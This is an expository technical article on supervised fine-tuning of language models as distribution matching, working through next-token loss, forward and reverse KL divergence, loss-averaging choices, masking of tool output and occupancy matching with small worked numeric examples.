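# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations as distribution matching: scope and limits

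## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and the idea of matching a distribution

Supervised fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns to reproduce responses written by a person or another model. The model in training is the learner, and the writer of the responses is the demonstrator. Each demonstration pairs a prompt, such as a question, with a response. Researchers often describe the method as matching a distribution, meaning that the learner should write each possible response as often as the demonstrator would. This description is correct under certain conditions.

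### From tokens to responses

A language model works on tokens, the units into which a program called a tokenizer cuts text. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. For example, "learning" commonly becomes "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The full list of tokens is called the vocabulary, and Meta's Llama 3 has one of about 128,000 entries.

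The model takes in a prefix, which is the prompt together with whatever part of the response already exists, and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. Writing x for the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the response y, and q for the learner:

q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

To produce text, software samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats until it samples a special end-of-text token.

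A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. It raises every probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two tokens into 0.94 and 0.06. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Training shapes the probabilities at temperature 1, so sampling at another temperature gives a different distribution of responses from the one that training produced. Developers also exclude unlikely tokens, because a long response offers many chances to draw one and a single one can derail it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection, reports sampling at temperature 1.0 but only from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99% of the probability.

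### The loss

For each demonstration, training computes

loss = −[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + log q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

and adjusts the learner's parameters to lower the average over all demonstrations. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the learner gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. This is the next-token cross-entropy loss, also called the negative log-likelihood. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it is the same loss as in pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. Fine-tuning differs in its data and in leaving the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the learner practises answering users and not imitating them.

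The target at each prefix is the single token the demonstrator wrote. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes this target as a distribution with all its probability on that token. The data do not include the demonstrator's own probabilities. If half the demonstrations for a prompt begin with "Yes" and half with "No", the learner arrives at an even split because that gives the lowest average loss.

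The prefixes also come from the demonstrations. When training scores the fifth token of a response, the four tokens before it are the demonstrator's, even where the model would have written something else. This practice is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, warn against confusing it with generation, in which the model continues from its own earlier output. Under teacher forcing, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it must when it makes one during generation.

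### Its place in current training

OpenAI first fine-tuned InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT adopted, on roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people. By Lambert's account, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million for its open Tülu 3 recipe two years later, most of them synthetic. A growing share of computing has since gone to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Beam's developers, for example, trained two specialised models, each with a short supervised phase to establish response formats and tool-calling syntax. The model for reasoning and long tasks then went through four weeks of reinforcement learning on more than 100 million sampled responses. Finally, the developers merged the two by on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes the responses and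 teacher models supply the targets for its tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning also comes first in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model built to run on users' own devices. Its developers mixed synthetic and human data and went through each dataset only about once, partly to keep the model's output varied. Fine-tuning can also be longer and come later. The developers of the open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) ran reinforcement learning first, looked for gaps in performance, and then fine-tuned the models to close them. This fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens for the largest model.

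The demonstrator in these recipes is often another model. An earlier version of Beam wrote the demonstrations for the reasoning model, and the developers filtered them for correctness and quality. The learner then matches the distribution of the earlier model's accepted responses, which may differ a good deal from the distribution of everything that model wrote.

Robotics has long used the same method under the name behaviour cloning. In this simplest form of imitation learning, researchers record what a demonstrator does in each situation, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces imitation learning from self-driving experiments in the 1980s to text generation today. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) calls behaviour cloning the most widely used approach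 in robot learning, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026), another robotics paper, calls the step supervised fine-tuning. In text generation, a prefix is a situation, the next token is an action, and a whole response is a trajectory, the robotics word for a complete run. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. This case is convenient because appending a token to a prefix has exactly one outcome, whereas a robot's surroundings may respond to the same movement in different ways.

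Behaviour cloning can also use a different loss. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulates it with the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions, which favours averages. If a demonstrator steers left of a tree half the time and right of it the other half, the prediction with the lowest squared error goes straight into the tree. The logarithmic loss on tokens instead fits a probability to each option, which makes it reasonable to describe the training as matching a distribution.

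### Measuring a mismatch

To define the measures with a small example, take a prompt whose response always has two tokens, each A or B. The demonstrator writes AA half the time and BB the other half. It chooses the first token with probability 0.5 for each option, then always repeats it. Now take a learner that chooses the first token the same way but repeats it only 90% of the time. It writes AA and BB with probability 0.45 each, and AB and BA with probability 0.05 each.

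Below, p is the demonstrator's distribution over whole responses to a prompt, and q is the learner's. Each sum runs over all possible responses. When there are many prompts, we average the result over them.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

No learner's expected loss can fall below the entropy of the demonstrator's distribution, which depends only on the demonstrator. For an even choice between AA and BB, this entropy is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

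The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL, averages over what the demonstrator writes:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

For the 90% learner, the forward KL is log(0.5/0.45), or 0.11. The learner's average loss is 0.69 on the first token and 0.11 on the second. The total, 0.80, is the entropy plus the forward KL.

The reverse KL averages over what the learner writes:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

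The reverse KL is infinite here because the learner sometimes writes AB and the demonstrator never does. A learner that always writes AA has a reverse KL of 0.69 but an infinite forward KL, because it never writes BB and the demonstrator sometimes does.

Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The total variation distance is 0.10 for the 90% learner. This is the easiest of the measures to interpret. If a grader scores every response between 0 and 1, the average scores of the learner and the demonstrator can differ by at most this distance.

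| Learner | AA | AB | BA | BB | Average loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the demonstrator | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the first token 90% of the time | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.11 | infinite | 0.10 |
| Always writes AA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Picks both tokens independently | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.50 |

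Papers use the names "forward" and "reverse" differently, so the order of the distributions inside the brackets is a safer guide than the name. Sun uses "forward" for the divergence with the demonstrator written first, which is the usual convention in work on fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues, discussing how a decision-maker departs from a default policy, use it for the divergence with the chosen policy first and the default second.

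### From single tokens to whole responses

The last learner in the table shows that matching the demonstrator's token frequencies at each position is not enough to match its distribution over responses. At each position, the learner produces A half the time and B half the time, as the demonstrator does, but half of its responses are ones the demonstrator would never produce. The next-token loss detects this fault because it scores the second token given the first. However, it cannot score behaviour on prefixes that only the learner would produce. For example, if responses had a third token, the demonstrations would contain no information about what should follow AB.

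Suppose a learner's next-token loss, on prefixes that the demonstrator wrote, is at or near its minimum. When do the whole responses that the learner writes on its own follow the demonstrator's distribution, exactly or approximately? Bachmann and Nagarajan recount a familiar worry that small errors add up over a response: if only one response is correct and the chance of error at each token is 1%, a 200-token response contains a mistake more than 86% of the time.

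A statement such as "supervised fine-tuning matches the demonstrator's distribution" can express three different claims, and discussions often slide from one to another.

Minimising the expected next-token loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL over whole responses. Sun states this for demonstrations in general, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) states it for a student model trained on a teacher's output. The two objectives are equivalent because the entropy of the data does not depend on the learner, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains in a short proposition. The equivalence is algebraic, so it holds for bad learners as well as good ones, and for every row of the table. Either objective can be used to rank learners, but that does not guarantee that training will find one near the top of the ranking.

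The claim that training reaches the optimum is separate and partly empirical. The chain rule of probability guarantees that, for any demonstrator, some next-token rule reproduces it. But the learner must be able to represent that rule, the demonstrations must be sufficient to identify it, and the optimiser must find it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the learner cannot represent the demonstrator, next-token training can do much worse on long responses than the best available parameter setting of the same learner.

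Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task on which training fails although a simple solution exists. The prompt describes a graph in which several separate paths fan out from a centre, and names a goal at the end of one path. The response must list the nodes from the centre to the goal. Tracing the path backwards from the goal solves the problem. Under teacher forcing, however, the prefix reveals the correct previous node, so the model can predict nearly every node by looking up the one edge that leads outward from there. Only the choice of path at the centre requires looking ahead, and once the model has learned the shortcut for the later nodes, little in the training signal teaches that choice. Transformer and Mamba models both failed on new graphs of the kind they had trained on. The task is deliberately minimal, so it shows that training can miss the optimum, but not how often this happens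 on ordinary text.

Nothing in the mathematics implies that the optimum is good behaviour. Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator in their analysis can be any policy, not necessarily an optimal one. Other work does assume optimality. Sun introduces behaviour cloning with data in which every action is optimal, and Zeng and colleagues call the source of the demonstrations an expert from the outset. Suppose that the demonstrator answers AA half the time and BB half the time, and that BB is wrong. A learner that copies the demonstrator exactly has a forward KL of zero but is wrong half the time. Filtering of the kind that Beam's developers applied addresses this problem by changing the data. If a correctness check removes every BB, only AA remains, and the same loss now has its optimum at a learner that is always right.

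## Why next-token training equals trajectory matching, premise by premise

A few lines of algebra show that next-token training is equivalent to matching the distribution of whole responses, given some premises about how developers collect demonstrations and compute the loss. Common training setups break some of these premises, and the same procedure then matches a different distribution.

### The chain rule

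Take one prompt, with p and q as before for the demonstrator's and the learner's distributions over responses. A response includes its end-of-text token, so stopping is one of the choices the learner has to match. Since the probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

log q(y) = log q(y₁) + log q(y₂ | y₁) + log q(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

The loss on a demonstration is this sum with its sign reversed, which is −log q(y). Averaging over the demonstrator's responses, then adding and subtracting log p(y), gives

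expected loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) does not depend on the learner's parameters, so a parameter change that lowers the expected loss by 0.1 nats also lowers the forward KL by exactly 0.1 nats. With many prompts, both sides become averages over prompts, as in Zeng and colleagues' objective. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) notes that this step requires a fixed distribution of prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning meets this requirement because the learner does not influence which prompts it trains on.

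The forward KL also splits into one term per token. Both p(y) and q(y) are products, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of next-token log-ratios, and

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ E[ KL( p(· | prefix) ‖ q(· | prefix) ) ]

where t runs over positions and E averages over the prefixes that the demonstrator writes at that position. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, derive this decomposition for a student model trained on a teacher.

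This is easy to check with the AA/BB demonstrator and a learner that starts with A 60% of the time, writes A after A 90% of the time, and writes B after B 80% of the time. On the first token, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. On the second token, the demonstrator always repeats itself, so the divergence is log(1/0.9) = 0.1054 after A and log(1/0.8) = 0.2231 after B. The demonstrator produces each prefix half the time, so the average is 0.1643. The total for the two positions is 0.1847 nats.

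We can also compute the same quantity from whole responses. The learner writes AA with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and BB with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The forward KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.54) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.32), again 0.1847. Adding the demonstrator's entropy of 0.6931 gives the expected loss, 0.8778.

For the total to equal the forward KL between responses, the second-token divergences must be averaged over the demonstrator's prefixes. The learner starts with A more often than the demonstrator does, so weighting the divergences by the learner's first-token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, would give 0.1525 instead of 0.1643.

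The procedure does not require the demonstrator's probabilities, since they enter only through the constant. Zhao and colleagues show that, at a given prefix, the gradient of the forward KL equals the average gradient of the loss on tokens sampled from the demonstrator. Training on sampled tokens is therefore a noisy but unbiased way of matching the demonstrator's full next-token distribution. A developer with access to the demonstrator's probabilities can avoid that noise by computing the divergence at each prefix directly. But many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, as Wiliński and colleagues point out, leaving developers with only the sampled text.

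The result depends on five premises:

- The demonstrations are independent draws from the demonstrator's distribution.
- Every token of every response has the same weight in the loss.
- Text from other parties, such as tool results and user turns, depends on the prefix but not on the learner's parameters.
- The demonstrator and the learner see the same context.
- The claim concerns the expected loss over everything the demonstrator might write, not the average loss on one sample.

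### Where the demonstrations come from

In the derivation, p is the distribution of the process that put responses into the dataset, which may differ from the writer's usual behaviour. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write demonstrations at temperature zero. Fine-tuning on such data matches a distribution that puts nearly all its probability on one response per prompt, even if DeepSeek-V3.2's answers would vary widely at temperature 1.

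Selection has a similar effect, as with Beam's filtered demonstrations. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from Nvidia, describes building part of the model's long-document training data by sampling eight reasoning traces per question, grouping them by answer, and keeping the shortest trace from the largest group. A learner that matches this data perfectly will reason more briefly than the teacher.

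Pooling demonstrations from several writers produces a mixture of their distributions. If the AA/BB demonstrator were two people, one who always writes AA and one who always writes BB, the learner would train towards the same even split.

Independence affects how quickly the average loss over the sample converges to the expected loss. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that each trajectory is drawn independently, as is usual in theoretical work on the subject. An annotator who reuses phrases from earlier answers violates this assumption. If each demonstration taken alone still follows p, the expected loss is unchanged, because the expectation of an average does not depend on how its terms are related. But the sample average converges more slowly, so 10,000 such demonstrations may give an estimate no more precise than far fewer independent ones would.

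In practice, training minimises the loss on a sample, so the algebra holds with the empirical distribution in place of p. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes this substitution explicit by treating the empirical distribution as an approximation to an unknown teacher. The quality of the approximation depends on the number of demonstrations. If the demonstrator saw something the learner cannot see, such as a hidden instruction, the algebra still holds, but p becomes the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over the hidden information.

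### How the loss is averaged

The premise of equal weights is easy to violate by accident, because a training program must combine many token losses into one number and usually averages them.

Suppose the demonstrator answers a prompt with a two-token response half the time and an eight-token response the other half. The summed loss has the expected value

−[0.5 log q(short) + 0.5 log q(long)]

and is lowest when the learner gives each response a probability of 0.5. Now divide each response's loss by its length before averaging:

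−[0.25 log q(short) + 0.0625 log q(long)]

An expression of this form is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the coefficients, which here means 0.8 and 0.2. The optimal learner now gives the short answer four times as often as the long one, and its responses average 3.2 tokens, compared with the demonstrator's 5. In general, averaging the loss within each response moves the optimum from p(y) to a distribution proportional to p(y) divided by the length of y.

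Cundy and Ermon (2023) warn in a footnote to *SequenceMatch* that averaging each example's loss over its length gives an inconsistent estimator, meaning that it settles on the wrong value however large the sample. *VCORE* (2025), a paper on training models with worked reasoning, still takes the expected value of this length-averaged loss as its objective, and notes that uniform token weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient. That is correct for this objective, but minimising it does not match the distribution of responses.

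Dividing each response's loss by its length changes the optimum for a prompt only when responses to that prompt differ in length. If they all have ten tokens, the division scales the prompt's whole loss by a tenth and leaves its optimum unchanged. When lengths vary only between prompts, a learner that can match the demonstrator on every prompt will therefore still do so. If it can't, it must trade accuracy on some prompts for accuracy on others, and the division gives prompts with long responses less weight in that tradeoff.

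Training programs commonly average the loss over all the scored tokens in a batch, so each token's coefficient is one divided by the number of scored tokens in that batch. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of language models for speech, points out that tokens in batches with fewer targets count for more, and uses a fixed divisor to remove the difference. With one response per batch, averaging over the batch is the same as averaging within each response. With large, shuffled batches, the token count barely varies and the loss comes close to the plain sum. Grouping responses of similar length, with the same number in every batch, brings back the preference for short responses. The study also notes that the coefficient alone does not determine how far the parameters move, because the AdamW optimiser scales each step by the recent history of gradients.

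Some developers deliberately depart from equal token weights. The *Nemotron 3 Super* team first fine-tuned with a token average over each large batch, then switched to averaging within each conversation, because a single stage of fine-tuning had made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. In a batch with one answer of 10 tokens and another of 9,990, the token average gives the short answer a thousandth of the weight, while the conversation average gives it half. The team reports that the second stage restored performance on short outputs and kept the reasoning ability. However, that stage also used longer sequences, a smaller batch and added long-context data, so the change of loss may not explain the whole improvement. The plain sum over tokens has the right optimum for short and long answers alike, but a finite model trained for a finite time may not reach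 it and can still do poorly on tasks that contribute few tokens.

The same choice of how to average the loss arises in reinforcement learning, but the token average is assessed differently there. Lambert gives the example of a five-token response with a total loss of 14 and a ten-token response with a total loss of 19. Averaging within each response first gives 2.35, and averaging over all fifteen tokens gives 2.2. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the token average as the option that favours length, since long responses contribute more to it. In reinforcement learning the model generates the responses itself, and no external standard determines how long they should be. In supervised fine-tuning the demonstrations set that standard, and weighting all tokens equally reproduces their lengths.

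### Tool results and user turns

Many current demonstrations record an agent at work. The model writes a command, a program returns its output, and the model continues from there. Such a trajectory contains tokens that the learner will never have to write, such as the program's output.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, treat this situation for robots. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each action given the situation, and the probability of each new situation given the last one and the action. The environment produces the latter in the same way whoever is acting. In the ratio p(τ)/q(τ) for a trajectory τ those factors therefore cancel, leaving only the actions:

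log [p(τ) / q(τ)] = Σₜ log [p(actionₜ | prefix) / q(actionₜ | prefix)]

For language models, the practical counterpart is a mask, which lists the tokens to leave out of the loss. The masked tokens stay in the prefix, so the model still conditions on them.

In a variant of the running example, a tool writes the second token and always echoes the first. The learner still starts with A 60% of the time, so the trajectory is AA 60% of the time and BB 40%. The forward KL between trajectories is 0.0204, which comes entirely from the first token, and a loss that masks the second token measures exactly this. Without the mask, the loss would include another 0.1643 for the learner's poor predictions of the tool's token, even though the tool would always supply the right one. But if the learner writes the second token itself, masking it hides a real fault, because the masked divergence is still 0.0204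 while the divergence between responses is 0.1847. A mask therefore preserves the equivalence only when it covers tokens that something other than the learner will write.

Masking tool output is standard practice. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems by running code, masks the interpreter's output so that the model does not memorise results the interpreter will compute anyway. *ACC* (2026) objects that the masked loss mostly supervises the choice of the next tool call, so a model never learns to combine evidence scattered over many turns. This goes too far, because by the paper's own formula the loss on the final answer depends on the whole history, including every tool result, and a model that ignores the evidence will predict that answer badly. The formula supports only a weaker complaint, that this part of the signal comes from few tokens and reaches the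 tool results only indirectly.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) proposes unmasking tool output while keeping the prompt masked. It argues that predicting what a command will print requires anticipating what the command will do, which is useful to an agent even though it never writes the output itself. In terms of matching, the extra loss adds a second task. This leaves the best actions unchanged for a learner flexible enough to do both tasks perfectly, because commands and outputs follow different prefixes. For a learner with limited capacity, the extra loss can help or hurt, and the equivalence doesn't determine which.

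The premise about other parties also requires the environment to respond to the learner as it did to the demonstrator. Synthetic data may not meet this requirement, as in one pipeline behind *Nemotron 3 Super* where language models played the user, the assistant and the tools. Real users and tools respond differently from simulated ones, so a learner could copy the assistant's choices at every prefix and still produce different trajectories in use. It would then also meet prefixes that the simulation rarely or never produced.

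### Conditionals, trajectories and occupancy

Sun starts from reinforcement learning and reaches the equivalence by treating each prefix as a state and each next token as an action. He compares three things a learner might match.

One distribution to match is the demonstrator's next-token distribution at each prefix the demonstrator writes. Sun calls this the "action marginal distribution", which is confusing because a marginal distribution would normally ignore the prefix, but his formula conditions on it. Minimising the forward KL at these prefixes gives the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

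Matching the distribution over whole trajectories leads, by the chain rule, to the same sum of token losses. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, repeat the comparison with the prompt held fixed and conclude that the two approaches yield "exactly the same learning objective". The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adopts their result and presents fine-tuning and some forms of reward modelling as ways of minimising different divergences between the same two distributions.

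The remaining target is occupancy, which measures how often each pair of a prefix and a next token comes up. To compute it, record every such pair in a large number of responses and work out the share of each pair in the total. Matching occupancy leads to a different loss. Consider responses of K tokens, numbered from 0 to K − 1. The pair at position k comes up only if the writer has produced every token up to and including k, so the logarithm of its probability under the learner contains k + 1 next-token terms:

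log q(y₀) + log q(y₁ | y₀) + … + log q(yₖ | y₀, …, yₖ₋₁)

Averaging over the K positions counts the first token K times, since every pair includes it, and the last token only once. Token k appears in the pairs at positions k, k + 1 and so on up to K − 1, which makes K − k of them. After division by K, its weight is

(K − k) / K

This is Sun's factor. Sun numbers the tokens from 0 to K, which makes K + 1 tokens. Taken literally, this gives the last one, the end-of-text token, a weight of zero, so it would drop out of the loss. The factor is exact for K tokens numbered from 0 to K − 1.

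For two-token responses, the weights are 1 and ½. The learner from the earlier check has an occupancy divergence of 0.0204 + ½ × 0.1643 = 0.1025. The next table adds two learners whose ranking differs between the two targets.

| Learner | First token | Second token | Trajectory KL | Occupancy KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A 60% of the time; repeats A 90% and B 80% of the time | 0.0204 | 0.1643 | 0.1847 | 0.1025 |
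| Starts with A 70% of the time; always repeats | 0.0872 | 0 | 0.0872 | 0.0872 |
| Starts with A 50% of the time; repeats 90% of the time | 0 | 0.1054 | 0.1054 | 0.0527 |

Trajectory matching ranks the learner that always repeats above the one that repeats 90% of the time, and occupancy matching reverses that order. An exact copy of the demonstrator scores zero on both, so the choice of target matters only for imperfect learners.

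Sun suggests that the extra weight on early tokens could guard against compounding errors, since an early mistake affects every prefix after it. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because a late token can ruin a response as thoroughly as an early one. The learner that ranks higher by occupancy writes AB or BA a tenth of the time, which the demonstrator never does, while the lower-ranked learner only gets the proportions of AA and BB wrong.

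The factor also depends on how finished responses are treated. Cundy and Ermon let a finished response stay in its final state forever and discount position k by γᵏ, with γ below 1. Repeating the count with their definition gives token k a weight of γᵏ. As γ approaches 1, the weights become equal and the occupancy target becomes the trajectory target. The linear decline in Sun's version therefore comes from ending the count at the last token.

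Experiments offer little support for weighting tokens by position, though the evidence comes from pretraining. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) tried several position-based weighting schemes, keeping the average weight at 1. None improved on uniform weights, even though tokens at some positions are harder to predict than at others.

The difference between these targets matters more in robotics. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) puts a range of imitation methods in a common form and observes that behaviour cloning matches only the demonstrator's choices in each state. Adversarial methods, which train a second model to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, also match how often the demonstrator visits each state. The paper found that in simulated control tasks, matching state visits accounted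 for most of the adversarial methods' advantage over behaviour cloning, which was largest when demonstrations were scarce.

Ke and colleagues instead describe behaviour cloning as matching entire trajectories. Both descriptions are accurate. A learner that makes the demonstrator's choices in every state the demonstrator visits will also visit those states as often as the demonstrator does, and Ghasemipour and colleagues agree that all these methods recover the demonstrator at the optimum. The methods differ in how they score a learner that falls short. Ke and colleagues also prove that the divergence between trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between average state-action distributions, because averaging over time discards information. Consistent with this, no occupancy figure in the table exceeds the trajectory figure beside it.

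Occupancy is unusually simple for text because a prefix contains its own history. Rohatgi and colleagues call such a process accretive. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, so calculating how often it gets there means adding up all of them, and in practice researchers have to run the learner and observe. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, so its probability under the learner is a simple product, and a developer can compute the forward KL between occupancies from the demonstrations alone, up to a constant. For text, the forward version of occupancy matching is therefore ordinary fine-tuning with different token weights, and it provides no information about prefixes absent from the demonstrations.

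### Is this only maximum likelihood?

This may not be new to a statistician. Choosing the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability is a standard method called maximum likelihood estimation, and textbooks have long described it as minimising the forward KL from the data's distribution to the model's. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* presents fine-tuning in these terms.

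The objection is right about the training procedure. The loss, its gradient and its optimum are the same under either description, so a developer who adopts the trajectory reading has no reason to change the code. The reading does not reduce the number of demonstrations needed or explain why the demonstrator chose one response over another. The order of the terms does not change a sum, and standard programs already process whole responses, which weakens Sun's suggestion that the reading might be a reason to sample tokens in sequence during training instead of at random. How often each token is sampled does matter. Drawing tokens evenly from the pool of all response tokens gives the plain sum, while drawing a response first and then one token from it brings back the length-averaged loss, which favors short answers.

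The trajectory-matching reading is more useful for connecting a loss measured on the demonstrator's prefixes to the responses a learner writes unaided. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them. For the learner with a forward KL of 0.1847, the bound is 0.30 and the actual distance is 0.18. If a grader scores responses from 0 to 1, the average scores of the learner and the demonstrator therefore differ by at most 0.18, even though training never scored a response the learner had written. Maximum likelihood implies the same bound, but only when the unit of data is the whole response.

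Using the bound requires knowing the KL, but training only measures the loss. A loss of 0.88 nats could come from this learner or from a perfect copy of a less predictable demonstrator. If the demonstrator is a model whose probabilities are available, a developer can estimate its entropy from the average log-probability it assigns to its own demonstrations and subtract that from the loss, but no such estimate exists for human writers.

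Viewing fine-tuning as distribution matching also suggests matching something other than trajectories. Wiliński and colleagues compare responses on eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and length. Their method trains a small classifier to tell demonstrations from the learner's responses, then rewards the learner for responses that resemble the demonstrations. They started from a three-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations. A judge model preferred its answers to the original model's in 79.0% of comparisons without a tie before the further training, and in 85.8% afterward. Some of the gain may come from the separate model that supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. But rewarding those two scores directly, without reference to the demonstrations, lowered the figure to 73.8%.

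## What the direction of the divergence explains

The forward KL averages over what the demonstrator writes and the reverse KL over what the learner writes, so they can penalize the same mistake very differently. Researchers often use this difference to explain how fine-tuned models behave. The explanation works only when the learner doesn't fully match the demonstrator. Few experiments have tested it by changing the direction of the divergence while holding everything else fixed.

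### The cost of each kind of mistake

A mode is a response, or a group of similar responses, that is much more probable than nearby alternatives. The AA/BB demonstrator has two modes. A mass-covering fit gives probability to everything the target produces, even if that means also giving probability to things the target never produces. A mode-seeking fit concentrates on part of what the target produces and may leave out the rest.

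Suppose a learner never writes a response that the demonstrator writes 1% of the time, and keeps all the others in proportion. Its forward KL is infinite, because the sum contains 0.01 × log(0.01/0), but its reverse KL is only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If the learner instead writes nonsense 1% of the time, which the demonstrator never does, and otherwise keeps the demonstrator's proportions, the two values swap.

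Ke and colleagues describe the forward KL as having no explicit penalty for output that the demonstrator would never produce. It still penalizes such output indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and any probability the learner gives to such output is taken away from the demonstrator's responses. This indirect penalty is 0.01 nats when such output makes up 1% of what the learner produces and 0.69 nats when it makes up half.

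### A learner that cannot see its first token

These costs matter when a learner has to make some mistake or other. Take a learner that cannot see its first token when it chooses the second. It picks A with probability a in the first position and with probability b in the second, whatever came first. It therefore writes AA with probability ab and BB with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and its forward KL from the AA/BB demonstrator is

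KL(p ‖ q) = −log 2 − ½[log a + log(1 − a) + log b + log(1 − b)]

The forward KL is lowest when a and b are both ½, where it equals log 2. The learner then writes AA, BB, AB and BA equally often, so half its output is something the demonstrator never writes.

The reverse KL is infinite if the learner has any probability of writing AB or BA. Those probabilities are a(1 − b) and (1 − a)b, and both are zero only if a and b are both 1 or both 0. To keep it finite, the learner must always write AA or always write BB, and where training starts determines which. Either way, the reverse KL is log(1/0.5), which is again log 2.

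Both learners are also equally far from the demonstrator in total variation distance, so which is better depends on the use. If AB and BA are programs that crash, the learner that always writes AA is much better. But if someone samples many candidate answers and BB is sometimes the only useful one, that learner will never produce it.

Minimising the reverse KL doesn't always concentrate the learner on a single mode. If the demonstrator repeats its first token with probability r and switches otherwise, the restricted learner still does best under the forward KL with an even split over the four responses, whatever r is. Under the reverse KL with r at 0.98, it does best choosing A about 97.6% of the time in each position (or B, by symmetry), so 95% of its responses are AA. With r at 0.8, the even split is best under the reverse KL too. The change comes at r = e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. Below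 that, the demonstrator produces AB and BA often enough that the learner would gain less by avoiding them than it would lose by giving up BB.

The usual textbook example uses a bell curve instead of tokens. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) fits a single bell curve to a distribution with more than one peak. Minimizing the forward KL spreads the curve over all the peaks and the regions between them, while minimizing the reverse KL places it on one peak. The caption attributes this difference to a "capacity mismatch", a qualification that later accounts often omit.

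### When both directions have the same minimum

Both divergences are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Once the learner can condition its second token on its first, it can match the AA/BB demonstrator exactly, producing BB as often as the demonstrator does and never producing AB. This match minimizes both divergences.

Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, state this as a lemma and use it to justify replacing a reinforcement learning objective, which amounts to a reverse KL, with a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, which minimises a forward KL and needs less compute. They also prove that close to the target, the gap between the two divergences is at most a constant times the cube of the total variation distance, if learner and target can produce the same set of responses. For example, a learner that always repeats its first token but starts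 with A 55% of the time has a forward KL of 0.00503 and a reverse KL of 0.00501. If it starts with A 90% of the time, they are 0.51 and 0.37.

The direction can therefore affect the trained model only through limited capacity, unfinished training or finite data.

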